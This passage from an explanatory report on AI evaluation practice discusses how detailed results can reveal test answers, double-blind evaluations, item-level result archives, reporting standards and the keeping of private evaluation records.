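Detailed results can also reveal a test's answers. Suppose a test has 300 questions with four options each, and the developer can see the questions and retake the test. If the developer gets a mark for each question, it can work out every answer in three attempts by choosing a different option each time. The full answer key contains 600 bits of information. A total score provides at most 8.2 bits and a pass/fail result at most one, so learning the whole key would take at least 73 attempts with total scores and at least 600 with pass/fail results. An evaluator who plans to reuse a test therefore has a good reason to report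 only coarse results after each attempt, and can publish the marks for each question after retiring the test.

Developers usually have access to the questions, because their most valuable models run on computers they control. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators have had to either send their questions to the developer, relying on contracts and promises not to log them, or have the developer hand over the model's weights.

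A Google DeepMind pilot, announced on 27 August 2026, is testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a secure area of Google's cloud. Cryptographic checks confirm that Google can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The partners are Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

This could help with biased test design as well as contamination, since a developer can't tailor a model or another test to questions it has never seen. But it doesn't help with questions that have already leaked, and outsiders have to trust checks that run on Google's own cloud service. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because the developer can't point out an error in the answer key unless the evaluator shows it the item. An independent reviewer who can see both the questions and the model's responses would reduce that problem.

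### Archives and reporting standards

Burnell and colleagues recommended in 2023 that evaluators release every item-level result. The main objection is contamination. The largest recent proposal for such releases is *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. Its archive, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, which covers at most about 15% of the possible model-item pairs. Between 11 and 252 models were tested on each dataset. For each response, the archive's format can record the original question, the exact input to the model, the model's settings and one or more scores.

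An archive like this can make comparisons much more precise. For the two models that scored 83 and 87 out of 100, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points if their results on each question are unrelated. It is only 2.0 points if the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more questions. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the item-level results to know which standard error applies.

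The proposal contains two replies to the contamination objection. First, a public list of benchmark items helps developers remove them from training data, and public responses help outsiders investigate suspected cheating. Second, archives can keep some items private, check who gets access, or delay the release of data. The second reply is stronger, because a dishonest developer could use a public list to train on the test.

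Delayed release is especially sensible for questions that no longer separate the latest models. An analysis in the proposal found that a substantial proportion of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions had become very easy for 72 models released after June 2024. Publishing such questions does little harm, and researchers can still use them to check whether the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

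The other objection is that releasing results creates extra work. Evaluators have to convert, check and upload the data, though they don't have to run the model again. OpenEval provides a common format and conversion tools to reduce this work, but somebody still has to maintain the archive and persuade people to contribute. The work falls mostly on those who publish and maintain the data, while every reader benefits, so a voluntary archive will probably attract too few contributions.

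Evaluators can explain their methods without publishing any test items. Standards for this include the US guidance NIST AI 800-2, which AAIMES Network describes as consistent with its own proposals, and STREAM, which covers how to describe evaluations in model reports. According to Reuel and colleagues, STREAM partly covers what a report should contain but has no format for recording individual runs. Their *Evaluation Cards* link a reported score to its source. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH is traced to its accuracy on the advanced maths part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before a test, such as setting its protocol, to separate preregistration systems.

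Most reports still fall far short of such standards. For the typical benchmark, Reuel and colleagues found only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Among reports on the same results, those from outside groups included 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat a test, while those from developers included none. These details are mostly settings, such as the prompt format or the maximum length of a response. Disclosing them would rarely help an attacker or contaminate a benchmark, so the reasons for withholding dangerous content don't justify leaving them out.

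### Keeping results that stay private

An evaluator who publishes only a verdict should usually keep the full results, because nobody can recover them from the verdict. Anyone who has them can calculate a different verdict later.

In the three-grade hazard test, the lenient verdict was good enough at L = 1 but worthless at L = 10. Suppose the developer decides after the test to publish the model's weights, which raises L from 1 to 10 because published weights can't be withdrawn. An evaluator who kept the grades can then issue a stricter verdict. An evaluator who also kept the transcripts can mark the responses again if a grader proves faulty or a model is found to have cheated.

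Someone could steal a stored collection of working jailbreaks, so the most dangerous material needs strict access controls and sometimes a deletion date. Developers may also worry that the evaluator will publish their exact scores later. In the honours scheme with a cost of 40, certification is only just worthwhile for the developer of a model that gets a plain "pass". If the model's quality is below 60, even a small chance that its exact score will become public is enough to deter the developer. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the certifier keeps its promise to withhold the scores, although it would prefer to reveal them once the test is done.

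An evaluator can make such a promise more credible by agreeing in advance who may see the results, for what purpose and when. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full record when it announces the verdict. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the record, but it lets a court or regulator that later sees the record check that nobody has altered it since.
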